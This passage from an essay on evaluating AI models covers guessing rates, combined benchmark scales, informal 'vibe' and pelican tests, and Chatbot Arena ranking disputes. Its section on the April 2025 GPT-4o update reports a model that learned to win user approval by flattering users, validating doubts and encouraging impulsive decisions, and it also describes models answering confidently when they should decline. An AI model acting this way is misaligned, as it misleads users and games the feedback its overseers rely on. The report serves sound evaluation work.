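The guessing rate, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, is the share of incorrect answers among all the questions that the model did not get right:

$$\text{guessing rate}=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partially correct}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

In autumn 2026 the rates for leading models differed widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and for Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Only Claude Fable 5.2 got more of the questions right than Astra, whose rate is high because it tends to answer when it should decline.

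Suppose two models each get 70 questions out of 100 right. On the other 30, the one with a 59% guessing rate gives about 18 wrong answers, and the one with a 4% rate gives about one. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would score them the same.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much, though. One that refused every question would have a perfect rate of 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the list at 8%. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. It gets 79% right, so it must get about 12% wrong, which means it guesses on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Whether that is better than a cautious model that knows less depends on how much harm a wrong answer does to the user.

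Comparing scores over time also takes care, and version numbers help readers avoid mistakes. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had dropped from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 59%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that guessing got worse again. The company moved to version 1.1 of the test in October and removed questions that had become too easy, so the two scores may come from different sets of questions.

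There is some evidence that the test is sound. Artificial Analysis compared the net scores of 86 models on its public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. If many models had memorised the public questions, they should have scored noticeably higher on those.

Benchmarks may have helped cause the fault. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that *SWE-bench* gives no more credit for admitting uncertainty than for submitting a wrong patch. A developer who trains models to do well under such rules has an incentive to make them guess. Supporters see this as a reason to write better scoring rules. They can fairly add that a benchmark penalizing wrong answers revealed the difference between 4% and 59%.

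The November tests also showed that GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts when answering questions about code, and it scored 14 points lower as a result. Such omissions are hard to notice for a reader who doesn't already know what the answer should contain.

### People who can't run their own tests

Few buyers have the time or knowledge to do this kind of work. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the French trade magazine LeMagIT (2026) compared OpenAI's claims with results from Artificial Analysis and Vals. It reported that neither tester found a major advance overall, although the model was strong at agentic programming and hallucinated much less. It also noted an 83% price rise. A manager who had seen only OpenAI's launch page would have had a different impression, and probably wouldn't have corrected it by trying the model for an afternoon.

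Benchmarks can also show costs that are hard to see in a chat window. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the Intelligence Index. Argon used more than twice as many output tokens per task, but with its launch discount it cost $1.99 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra. At the standard price, Argon would cost $3.98, more than Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol scored only one point lower and cost about 74 cents per task. A company that runs a million tasks could easily care more about that price difference than about one point.

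Officials depend on benchmarks too, since a developer may challenge their decision about a model's risks.

### Viral demonstrations

People who favour structured tests are often irritated by the demonstrations that spread online after every big release. Mehta (2026), in *Recreating Minecraft is Not a Benchmark*, complains that within an hour of GPT-6 Astra's launch, his feed was full of the same five tricks, including recreating Minecraft from one prompt, drawing a pelican on a bicycle, and making a ball bounce in a rotating box. Mehta calls these "demo-benchmarks" and objects that AI companies can easily optimise for them by the next release, because the prompts are few and widely known.

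Selective posting makes this worse. Suppose a model produces a working Minecraft clone in only 10% of attempts, and 50 people try it once each. There is a 99.5% chance that at least one of them gets a working game and has a video worth posting. About 45 will get a broken game, and most of them won't post it. People who see only the posted videos can't tell from them that the model usually fails.

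The demonstrations show that something is possible, which is useful to know when no earlier model could do it. They also test visual and interactive work that exams with answer keys leave out, but a benchmark can test this work too. In AA-3D, Artificial Analysis gives each model the same written briefs for interactive 3D scenes, and people compare the results in blind pairwise votes. The votes produce Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 1318 and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1271. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer Astra's scene about 57% of the time, a much smaller difference than a well-chosen video could make it seem.

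Mehta's point about optimisation also applies to any popular public benchmark. But benchmark developers can keep some items private and check whether models do suspiciously well on the public ones, which isn't possible with a pelican prompt that everybody uses.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Fixed conditions aren't much use for comparing two models that haven't been run on the same test. Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, scored 17% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. GPT-5 scored 27% on FrontierMath, where Llama 2-7B would presumably have scored zero. GPT-5 is obviously the better model, but these scores don't show by how much.

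*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) links results from different benchmarks through models that took several of them. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K but only 1% on a harder mock competition, where GPT-5 scored 91%. GPT-4 and the many other models that took both tests therefore help to connect models that took only one. With enough overlap, a computer can estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time.

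The formula behind this is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is a logistic function, which has an S-shaped curve. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly scores rise from near 0% to near 100%, and it is lower for a benchmark whose tasks range from very easy to very hard.

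For example, Ho and colleagues rate GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of 12%, 49% and 90%. All three models would score near 100% on a much easier benchmark, but a harder one can extend the scale.

Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three or fewer. The program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the actual scores. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change the fit, so the researchers fixed one old benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They warn that the scale probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Most models score near zero on those, where the curve is flat, so a low score shows that the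 test is too hard but not how hard it is.

Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results come in. It rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. For supporters of benchmarks, the index addresses two common complaints. Developers can't determine their scores by choosing a few flattering tests, because Epoch AI adds its own results and those of independent leaderboards. The index can also continue when an individual test is no longer useful.

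### Whether the scale has real units

A common objection is that benchmark scores lack a unit like the kilogram, which is the same amount anywhere on a weighing scale. A score is a percentage of whatever tasks the benchmark's creators chose to include. On a mathematics test with 300 problems, a rise from 30% to 50% means 60 more solved problems. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that those 60 problems share. If the test had included fewer of them, the same improvement would have looked small.

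If this is right, scores can roughly rank models, but they are poor evidence that progress is speeding up or slowing down. They can't show that a model is halfway to doing a mathematician's job.

Supporters can reply that a combined scale solves this problem, because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results and no longer depends on one author's choice of tasks. Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves" but says the scale is linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150.

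The reply works for the problem that equal gains in percentage score can reflect unequal gains in ability. Near the top of a test, a large gain in ability may add only a point or two, and the logistic curve corrects for that. The curve also lets Epoch AI convert an ECI value into an expected score on a particular benchmark, which gives the value some concrete meaning.

But those conversions can be quite inaccurate for an individual model. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Claude Opus 4.1 without extended thinking, o3-mini at its medium setting and an early Gemini 2.5 Flash all have an ECI of about 138.6. They scored 40%, 64% and 73% on the mock mathematics competition, so models with equal ECIs can differ greatly on the task a buyer needs them for. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities, and they chose it for simplicity. They also found that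 Claude models tended to beat the formula's predictions on coding and fall short on a test that uses images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

There is a deeper problem with the claim that the scale is linear. Suppose someone replaced every capability $C$ with $K=e^{C}$ and every difficulty $D$ with $H=e^{D}$. The formula would become

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{K_m^{\alpha_b}}{K_m^{\alpha_b}+H_b^{\alpha_b}},$$

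which predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. But the trend would look quite different. On the original scale, Ho and colleagues find that the best models gained a steady 0.55 units a year. On the new one, they would have multiplied their capability by about 1.7 each year. No benchmark result could settle which description is right, because both fit the data equally well. The even spacing comes from the researchers' choice of curve, so it can't be evidence that equal steps are equally impressive.

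Ho and colleagues convert their scale into METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A score of $C$ converts to a time horizon of $\exp(3.69\,C-4.58)$, and this formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The same rise of 0.55 units a year means that the time horizon multiplies by about 7.6 each year. Time is more tangible because people also use it outside AI testing, but the result still depends on which tasks METR chose to time.

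Adding more benchmarks doesn't necessarily fix the units either. Averaging 38 tests would cancel out many of their quirks if the tests were independent, but researchers tend to write tests that separate the models available at the time, and several developers may train for the same popular tests. Errors that the tests share will remain in the average. Epoch AI recognises part of this, warning that the index may overestimate models whose developers optimise heavily for benchmarks.

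One way to test the reply is to check whether a change in the trend also appears on a different scale. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% in October 2024. The acceleration is therefore unlikely to be just a quirk of the ECI, though the two measures aren't fully independent because they cover many of the same models. Both measures show faster progress in 2024, but only the ECI shows its speed nearly doubling.

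## The case for informal, hands-on testing

Ho and colleagues put 38 benchmarks on one scale. Someone who wants a model for lesson plans, or for a company's old accounting code, may find no similar task in any of them, because other people chose the tasks. The case for hands-on testing begins with this gap.

### The user's own work

In One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, business school professor Ethan Mollick complains about MMLU-Pro questions such as the average skull capacity of *Homo erectus* and the place named in the title of a 1979 Cheap Trick live album. He says he has no idea what anyone learns from a correct answer. He accepts that benchmarks taken together track a real rise in ability, but the few robust ones cover mathematics, science, reasoning and coding, so someone who wants help with writing or business advice has very little to consult.

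Mollick's alternative is to interview a model as an employer would interview a job candidate. In one test he pitched GuacaDrone, a company that would deliver guacamole by drone, and asked each model ten times to rate the idea from 1 to 10. He would have given it a 2 at most. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they differed widely between models. Grok rated the idea highly, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower ratings.

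An exam with an answer key can't include a question like this, because there is no correct rating. The answer still matters to a firm that plans to ask a model about thousands of decisions, since a consistent difference of three or four points would push all of them in the same direction. Some firms might even prefer the bolder model. But one silly pitch can't establish that a model is generally bold, because it may give high ratings only to ideas involving drones.

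Mollick says vibes testing can be enough for an individual, but that an organisation should write realistic scenarios from its own work, run them several times and have experts assess the results. This is close to a private benchmark, and he objects only to using benchmarks that somebody else made.

Programmer Edward Yang makes a similar complaint about coding benchmarks in his blog post *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*. Google's main results table for the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro included three coding tests. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests, Aider Polyglot takes them from teaching exercises, and SWE-bench Verified consists of bug fixes. Yang finds these tests useful but thinks they cover only a small part of what programmers want from a model.

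Some evidence suggests that people who choose models at work feel the same way. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their jobs or decided against using them. Academics generally thought public benchmarks were a suitable way to measure research progress. People in product and policy jobs were comfortable using scores to compare models, but mostly to rule out models with low scores. A high score didn't guarantee that a model would be deployed.

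The interviewees' most common complaint was that the benchmark's task differed from the job they had in mind. Some narrowed the gap by writing internal tests, but Hardy and colleagues report that even those were often inadequate for a substantive decision. So the interviews are better evidence for the complaint about public benchmarks than for any particular remedy. The researchers conducted 19 interviews, in September 2024, and recruited some participants through earlier ones, so the study can't show how common these views are.

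Mollick said in a 2026 talk that, besides its well-known strengths and weaknesses, AI has small ones "that you only know if you know your job really well". If he is right, the best person to test a model for a pharmacist's work is a pharmacist, even one who doesn't know benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro.

### Tests that developers haven't seen

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, distrusts benchmarks for a different reason. In March 2025 he described a crisis of evaluation. TBPN Digest's *Timeline* (2025) summarises his view that MMLU, SWE-bench and Chatbot Arena had either run their course or become targets for developers, and quotes his conclusion: "I don't really know how good these models are right now". He thought a collection of private tests might be a way forward, but wasn't sure.

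By the end of 2025, Karpathy had lost trust in benchmarks generally. He writes in a review, republished as *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), that he lost trust because companies train their models on practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmarks. He thinks this makes a model especially capable at tasks close to each benchmark, and he asks what it would look like to "crush all the benchmarks" and still not have general intelligence.

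Nobody builds practice tasks around a prompt that one accountant keeps in a notebook, so if a new model does better on it, the accountant can be fairly confident that the developer wasn't targeting that prompt. The improvement may still come from training on similar work, but then the accountant benefits anyway.

Karpathy also proposed collecting many such private judgements by treating companies' choices of model on OpenRouter as votes on ability and cost together, in a post quoted in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025). OpenRouter lets companies switch easily between models from different developers, and it publishes how much each model is used. Karpathy proposed using these choices because the companies have real work to do, their own private tests, and a reason to choose well.

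Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about nearly every model release, found that the OpenRouter ranking matched his own experience better than Chatbot Arena did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used every day, was 20th in the arena but first on OpenRouter for the month, with 1.21 trillion tokens. He also noted that one very large customer could skew the ranking by switching models. Token counts are also skewed towards models that write at length and models cheap enough for bulk work.

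#### The pelican on a bicycle

Willison is best known for his own test, in which he asks each new model to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". The SVG format describes a picture as text, in code for shapes and colours, so a model that only produces text can still draw in it. Anyone can look at the pelican and see roughly how well the model did. In his 2025 talk *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison explained that he had counted 30 significant releases in six months and found the usual scores and leaderboards increasingly unsatisfying.

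The prompt for a pelican riding a bicycle is now so famous that a developer could easily train for it. Willison (2025) argues in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that the developer would get caught. If a model suddenly drew an excellent one, he would ask it for other animals on other vehicles, and a drop in quality would reveal the training.

In July 2026, Castillo (2026) ran that check properly in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, combining eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts and having seven models draw each one three times. Another model rated the 1,008 drawings from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well the two fitted together. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd out of 48. Pelicans and bicycles may be hard to draw, so Castillo also estimated whether any company's model did better on them than the difficulty of each combination would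 predict. Of 21 such estimates, one was statistically significant, about what chance alone would produce.

The study is good evidence against blatant cheating by one company, but it does not rule out subtler kinds. The margins of error averaged about 0.6 points, too wide to detect a small boost. The adjustment for difficulty compares each company with the average of all seven, so if every company had trained on pelicans, the pelican prompts would look easier than they are and no company would stand out. However, the low overall rank makes a large shared boost unlikely. Castillo adds that a company could train on SVG drawing in general, which would raise scores on all 48 combinations.

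That seems to be happening. In autumn 2026, Willison wrote that Google was the only developer he knew of whose staff had worked specifically on SVG, and that they had boasted about their pelicans. In November, Google showed off Gemini 4 Carbon with a game in which the player explores its campus as a pelican on a bicycle, turning a blog's joke prompt into marketing material, much as had happened with popular benchmarks.

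The pelican test is also getting too easy. In November 2025 Willison thought even the best models' pelicans were "laughably awful". A year later he was calling Gemini's consistently great and had also started asking for a giant robot stomping around a map of New York. Mollick likewise reports that his usual request, an otter on a plane, no longer challenges the best image and video models. Informal tests saturate like benchmarks do. Their creators can replace them in a minute, but then nobody can compare the new results with the old ones.

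Willison calls the test "deeply unscientific" in his July 2026 response to Castillo. In April 2026, a model small enough to run on his laptop drew a better pelican than Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, Willison (2026) addressed the result to anyone who had been "(inadvisably)" taking the test seriously.

### Keeping a personal benchmark

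Improvised prompts are hard to compare from one month to the next, so Yang saves tasks from everyday work and reruns them on each new model. He considers adding a task whenever a leading model fails at something he expected it to manage in one attempt. This keeps the difficulty about right, and the failed attempt helps him write the grader because he already knows one wrong answer and why it is wrong.

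For one of his tasks, Yang wanted to convert a recording of a computer terminal into a series of plain-text frames, but the only available program produced animated GIFs. He gave a model that program's source code and asked for a new version that produced text. The model's version didn't reproduce the original's rules for when to start a new frame. The model succeeded once Yang explained those rules in the prompt. He thinks a good model should work them out from the code, so he used the prompt without that explanation in his benchmark.

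Yang built his collection on the work of Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who had extracted nearly 100 tests from his own conversations with AI models. Most of Carlini's tests run the code that the model writes and check what it does. Their only informal feature is that one person chose them all. Mollick's version needs no code. In a 2024 passage that Willison quotes, he advised people to keep an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do, and to try them again whenever a new model comes out.

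Saving only the tasks that one model fails biases later comparisons against that model. Suppose two models each solve 80% of a programmer's tasks, and their failures are unrelated. If the programmer works with the first model and saves 20 tasks that it got wrong, the second will probably solve about 16 of them and look far better, although the two are equally good. The programmer could avoid this by trying both models on a task before deciding whether to save it, or by also saving some of the successes.

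Yang also wants people to publish their collections, and imagines a "Wikipedia of Coding Benchmarks" where anyone could pick the problems relevant to their work. Publishing would give up the secrecy that Karpathy's argument depends on, but Yang doesn't mind because he wants model developers to see what users need and train for it. A programmer who wants an independent check on the next model has more reason to keep their collection private.

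### Faults that nobody thought to test for

Hands-on testers often find something they weren't looking for. In November 2026, Willison ran the pelican prompt on Claude Fable 5.2 at each of its five effort settings. At the highest setting, the model used 128,000 tokens thinking and ran out before it drew anything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had failed the same way at a cost of $1.28, although one setting lower it drew a good pelican for less than six cents. A benchmark would probably have recorded the failure as a wrong answer, while Willison could warn his readers that the most expensive setting might return nothing.

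Mollick's writing tests show how a person can notice problems that a fixed rule would miss. He asked several models for a paragraph about someone who has 47 words left to speak in their lifetime and is holding their newborn child. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the word count wrong, which a simple program could have caught. GPT-5 got it right, but Mollick doubted that a person in that position would use all 47 words, which only an unusually thoughtful grader would think to check.

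But a person has to be able to recognise the fault. Goedecke points out that a weak chess player who loses every game can't tell whether the computer is still improving.

### What happens when researchers formalise vibe testing

Itzhak and colleagues studied how people vibe-test models and whether a computer could imitate them. They recruited 51 volunteers through social media. Nearly all were AI specialists or worked in other technical fields, and 92% used AI tools every day. Of those who answered, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had used one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Respondents most often said that benchmarks fail to measure how well a model fits their style and way of working.

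Users still care about right answers. When asked how they judge a model's output, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their work. The sample is a poor guide to the general public, and people who answer a post about testing AI models are probably keener on testing than most. The 86% figure also can't show whether the scores or the users were wrong.

The team then collected 40 public comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Two AI models, which the researchers had picked by vibe testing, extracted each case in which someone tried a specific task and gave an opinion of the result. The researchers checked these cases by hand and sorted what people had done into two lists. The first list has seven items that describe the input, such as how tight the instructions are and whether the user supplies reference material. The second list has eleven items that describe how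 people judge the output, including friction (resistance to what the user is trying to do) and whether the model handles a vague request sensibly.

These two lists became the basis for an automated vibe test, which works in three steps:

1. A model turns a short description of a user into a profile of how that user asks questions and what they value in an answer.
2. A model rewrites benchmark problems as that user might ask them, while trying to keep the task the same.
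3. Other models compare two answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer passes the benchmark's tests, it wins. Otherwise the judges consider qualities such as clarity and tone, weighted by what the user cares about.

Itzhak and colleagues invented four users, from a beginner who needs Python for a statistics course to an advanced developer who wants concise code. They used 100 short programming problems from a benchmark called MBPP+. As a control, they also reworded the problems without adding anything about the user. The results for GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, changed dramatically:

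| Imagined user | GPT-5.1 wins, original prompts | GPT-5.1 wins, neutral rewording | GPT-5.1 wins, personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

For the beginner, the judges almost always preferred the smaller model's answers when the prompts were the original problems, but they usually preferred GPT-5.1's when the prompts were personalised. Neutral rewording made hardly any difference, so new wording alone can't explain the change. Length doesn't explain it either. Adding one to three relevant words, such as asking for a "simple" function, raised GPT-5.1's share from 3% to 16%.

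This is probably because GPT-5.1 gives short answers unless it has a reason not to, while GPT-OSS-20B explains things like a tutor. GPT-5.1 adapted once the prompt made clear that a beginner was asking, but a real beginner may not think to mention that and would then get the short answer. The benchmark's own tests would not have shown any of this, because both models solved about 94% of the original problems. Which model suits a particular beginner depends on how they write their prompts, and the easiest way to find out is to let them try both.

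#### How solid the reversal is

The beginner's result is less certain than it looks in the table. GPT-5.1 wrote the personalised prompts and was also one of the three judges. When Qwen3-32B wrote the prompts instead and GPT-5.1 was not a judge, GPT-5.1 won only 40% of the beginner's comparisons. That is still far more than the 4% it won on the original prompts in the same experiment, but GPT-5.1 was no longer the preferred model.

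Itzhak and colleagues suspect that the fall came from the change of judges, since GPT-5.1 had rated its own answers more favourably. Their other figures suggest that the prompt writer mattered too. With GPT-5.1's prompts, Qwen3-14B, the only judge that wasn't also a contestant, still preferred GPT-5.1 72% of the time. If the three judges counted equally towards the original 77%, removing GPT-5.1 as a judge could not have brought the figure below about 65%. The rest of the fall probably came from the prompts.

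Human judges couldn't settle the matter. Six graduate students compared pairs of answers from the point of view of a beginner or an advanced developer. They agreed with each other 94% of the time on the original prompts but only 40% on the personalised ones, which was no better than chance. Their agreement with the AI judges fell from 89% to 50%.

There were only eight personalised comparisons, against 24 with the original prompts. The answers were long, and several students admitted to skimming. They also found it hard to judge whether an answer met an imaginary person's technical preferences. The AI judges agreed perfectly on these items, but the researchers had selected items on which the judges largely agreed. Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive and acknowledge that the AI judges may share a bias. The students also never compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, so no human checked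 the beginner's reversal.

The study shows that a ranking can depend heavily on how a user phrases the task. No one in the experiment judged answers to their own questions, though, so it doesn't show that people who vibe-test choose the model that serves them best.

### The GPT-4o update

Supporters of hands-on testing can also point to a case in which a company overruled its own testers and regretted it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

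OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, briefly states that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and not enough to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the GPT‑4o update came to be released.

OpenAI had tested the model on fixed sets of questions about matters such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results of these "offline" tests generally looked good. It had also run A/B tests, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy.

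OpenAI's experts also spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o before, but nobody identified it as the problem this time, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a feeling its testers couldn't fully explain. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

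The good A/B test results should have been less reassuring than they seemed. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B tests also counted thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in them.

OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to explain even small updates in future.

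Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. The newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic. It estimated that the company had hundreds of signals to check before a release, and said that relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky".

The case shows that experienced testers can sense a serious fault that a large company's other checks have missed. But the ordinary users in the trial also judged the model by how it felt to use, and they liked it. The case is therefore a reason to listen to experts who know what the model is supposed to do, and to be wary of relying on quick approval from everyone else.

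It also can't show how often such experts are right. OpenAI hasn't published how many earlier updates felt slightly off to someone but caused no trouble. If, for example, 5 updates in 100 had a serious fault, and testers felt uneasy about 4 of those 5 but also about 19 of the 95 sound ones, only 4 of their 23 warnings, about 17%, would be correct. Holding back all 23 updates might still be sensible if a delay lasts a week and a bad release reaches the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

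## The case for organising human judgement

Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, its expert testers were uneasy but its trial users were pleased, and the company had no agreed rule for weighing the two reactions. People who favour organised human judgement want such a rule in place before anyone tries the model. They still use human judges, because checking replies against an answer key won't show whether a reply is patronising or a chart is cluttered. But the evaluator decides in advance who will judge, what they will see and how their opinions will be converted into a score.

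One way to organise human judgement is to collect votes from a huge number of strangers, who can ask the models whatever they like. Another is to give a model a few pieces of real work and have people who know the job mark the results.

### Voting on Chatbot Arena

Researchers based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. If a model reveals its identity during the conversation, the site doesn't count the vote.

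The visitor still chooses the prompt and the standard for judging the answers, as in any vibe test. But the models' names are hidden, so a developer's reputation can't sway the vote, and the votes are pooled, so one person's odd taste has little effect on the result.

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things that people compare two at a time. Each AI model gets a rating $R$, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

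$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

If A leads by 50 points, the exponent is $-0.125$, the second term in the denominator is about 0.75, and A should win $1/1.75$, or about 57%, of the votes. With a 10-point lead A should win 51.4%, and with a 200-point lead 76%. A program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Only the gaps between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change the predictions.

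The formula closely resembles the curve that Ho and colleagues used to put benchmarks on one scale, except that it compares a model with another model instead of with a test. It is also related to the formulas behind chess ratings. The site at first updated its ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after games, but this gave recent votes extra weight. That makes sense for a chess player who is improving, but a fixed version of an AI model shouldn't get better over time, so in December 2023 the operators switched to fitting all the votes at once.

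Telling a 50-point lead from no lead takes about 380 direct votes, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. For a 10-point lead it takes about 9,500, though votes against shared opponents also help. A popular website can collect that many judgements, but no individual could.

In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues compared the voters' choices with experts'. Berkeley graduate students judged a sample of the same contests without knowing which model was which, using a search engine to check facts. They agreed with the original voters 72% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90%. By that measure, the crowd did nearly as well as another expert would have. But each of these contests pitted GPT-4 Turbo against a much weaker model, so the result can't show that voters are as reliable when two of the best models give long, plausible answers and one contains a subtle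 mistake.

### Llama 4 and the private variants

On 5 April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and announced that a version of one of them, Maverick, had a rating of 1417 on the site, by then called LMArena. This put it second overall. The version was different from the one people could download, and Meta noted in the announcement that it was experimental and optimised for conversation.

The operators published more than 2,000 contests involving Meta's customised model, and readers could see that its answers tended to be long, chatty and full of emojis. The downloadable version joined the ranking a few days later and came 32nd. The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters, and they tightened their rules.

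The voting had worked, in that people did prefer the experimental model's answers, but anyone who downloaded Maverick because of that ranking got a different product. The episode also shows that a developer can gain many places by tuning a model to win votes, which doesn't help a buyer who wants legal summaries without emojis.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made broader accusations. Several of its researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their data covered about two million contests and 243 models from 42 developers.

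They found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the three months before Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, some would have had lucky votes, and the highest rating would on average have been about two standard errors too high. If each rating had a standard error of 10 points, that would be about 20 points. To show that luck matters, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies finished 17 points apart, with four other models between them.

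Twenty extra points correspond to only about 53% of votes against an otherwise equal opponent, but they can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking. If the variants really differ, the developer also learns which style voters like best, and collecting more votes doesn't remove that advantage.

Singh and colleagues also objected to how the site distributed its contests and the resulting data. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Developers can train on the prompts they receive. When the researchers trained a model without arena data, it won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from the site. When arena data made up 70% of the training mixture, it won 49.9%. Its score on the MMLU exam barely changed, which suggests that it had become better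 at the arena's kind of question without learning much more in general.

The last complaint was that the site had quietly stopped showing some models to voters. Singh and colleagues counted 205 such models, while the operators had officially listed only 47 as retired. If visitors' questions get harder over the months, a model that has stopped competing keeps a rating based on easier questions, and the program has fewer shared opponents through which to compare it with newer models.

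#### The operators' reply

LMArena's operators disputed much of the analysis. They said that any developer could test models before release, that they had published this policy in March 2024, and that submitting more models than a competitor isn't unfair. They saw little sense in publishing scores for unreleased models that nobody else could try. They also argued that votes cast after a model's release would soon outweigh any lucky early results, and that the 112% figure came from ArenaHard, which uses an AI model as the judge, not from votes on the site.

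The point about dilution is a good answer to the problem of luck, as long as the company releases the variant it tested, but it doesn't address the complaint about learning what voters like. The operators are right that ArenaHard isn't the arena, but its prompts come from the site, so it is a reasonable place to look for an advantage from training on the site's data. Equal permission to test is also worth less to a university laboratory than to a company that can afford to build 27 variants.

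#### Correcting for style

The operators had already tried to deal with voters' fondness for long, elaborately formatted answers. In August 2024 they added terms to the rating formula for differences in style:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)}=r_A-r_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k.$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two ratings on a different scale. Each $z_k$ measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The program estimates the ratings and the weights $\gamma_k$ together from the votes. If long answers win more often whichever model writes them, the weight for length accounts for that advantage, so the ratings no longer include it.

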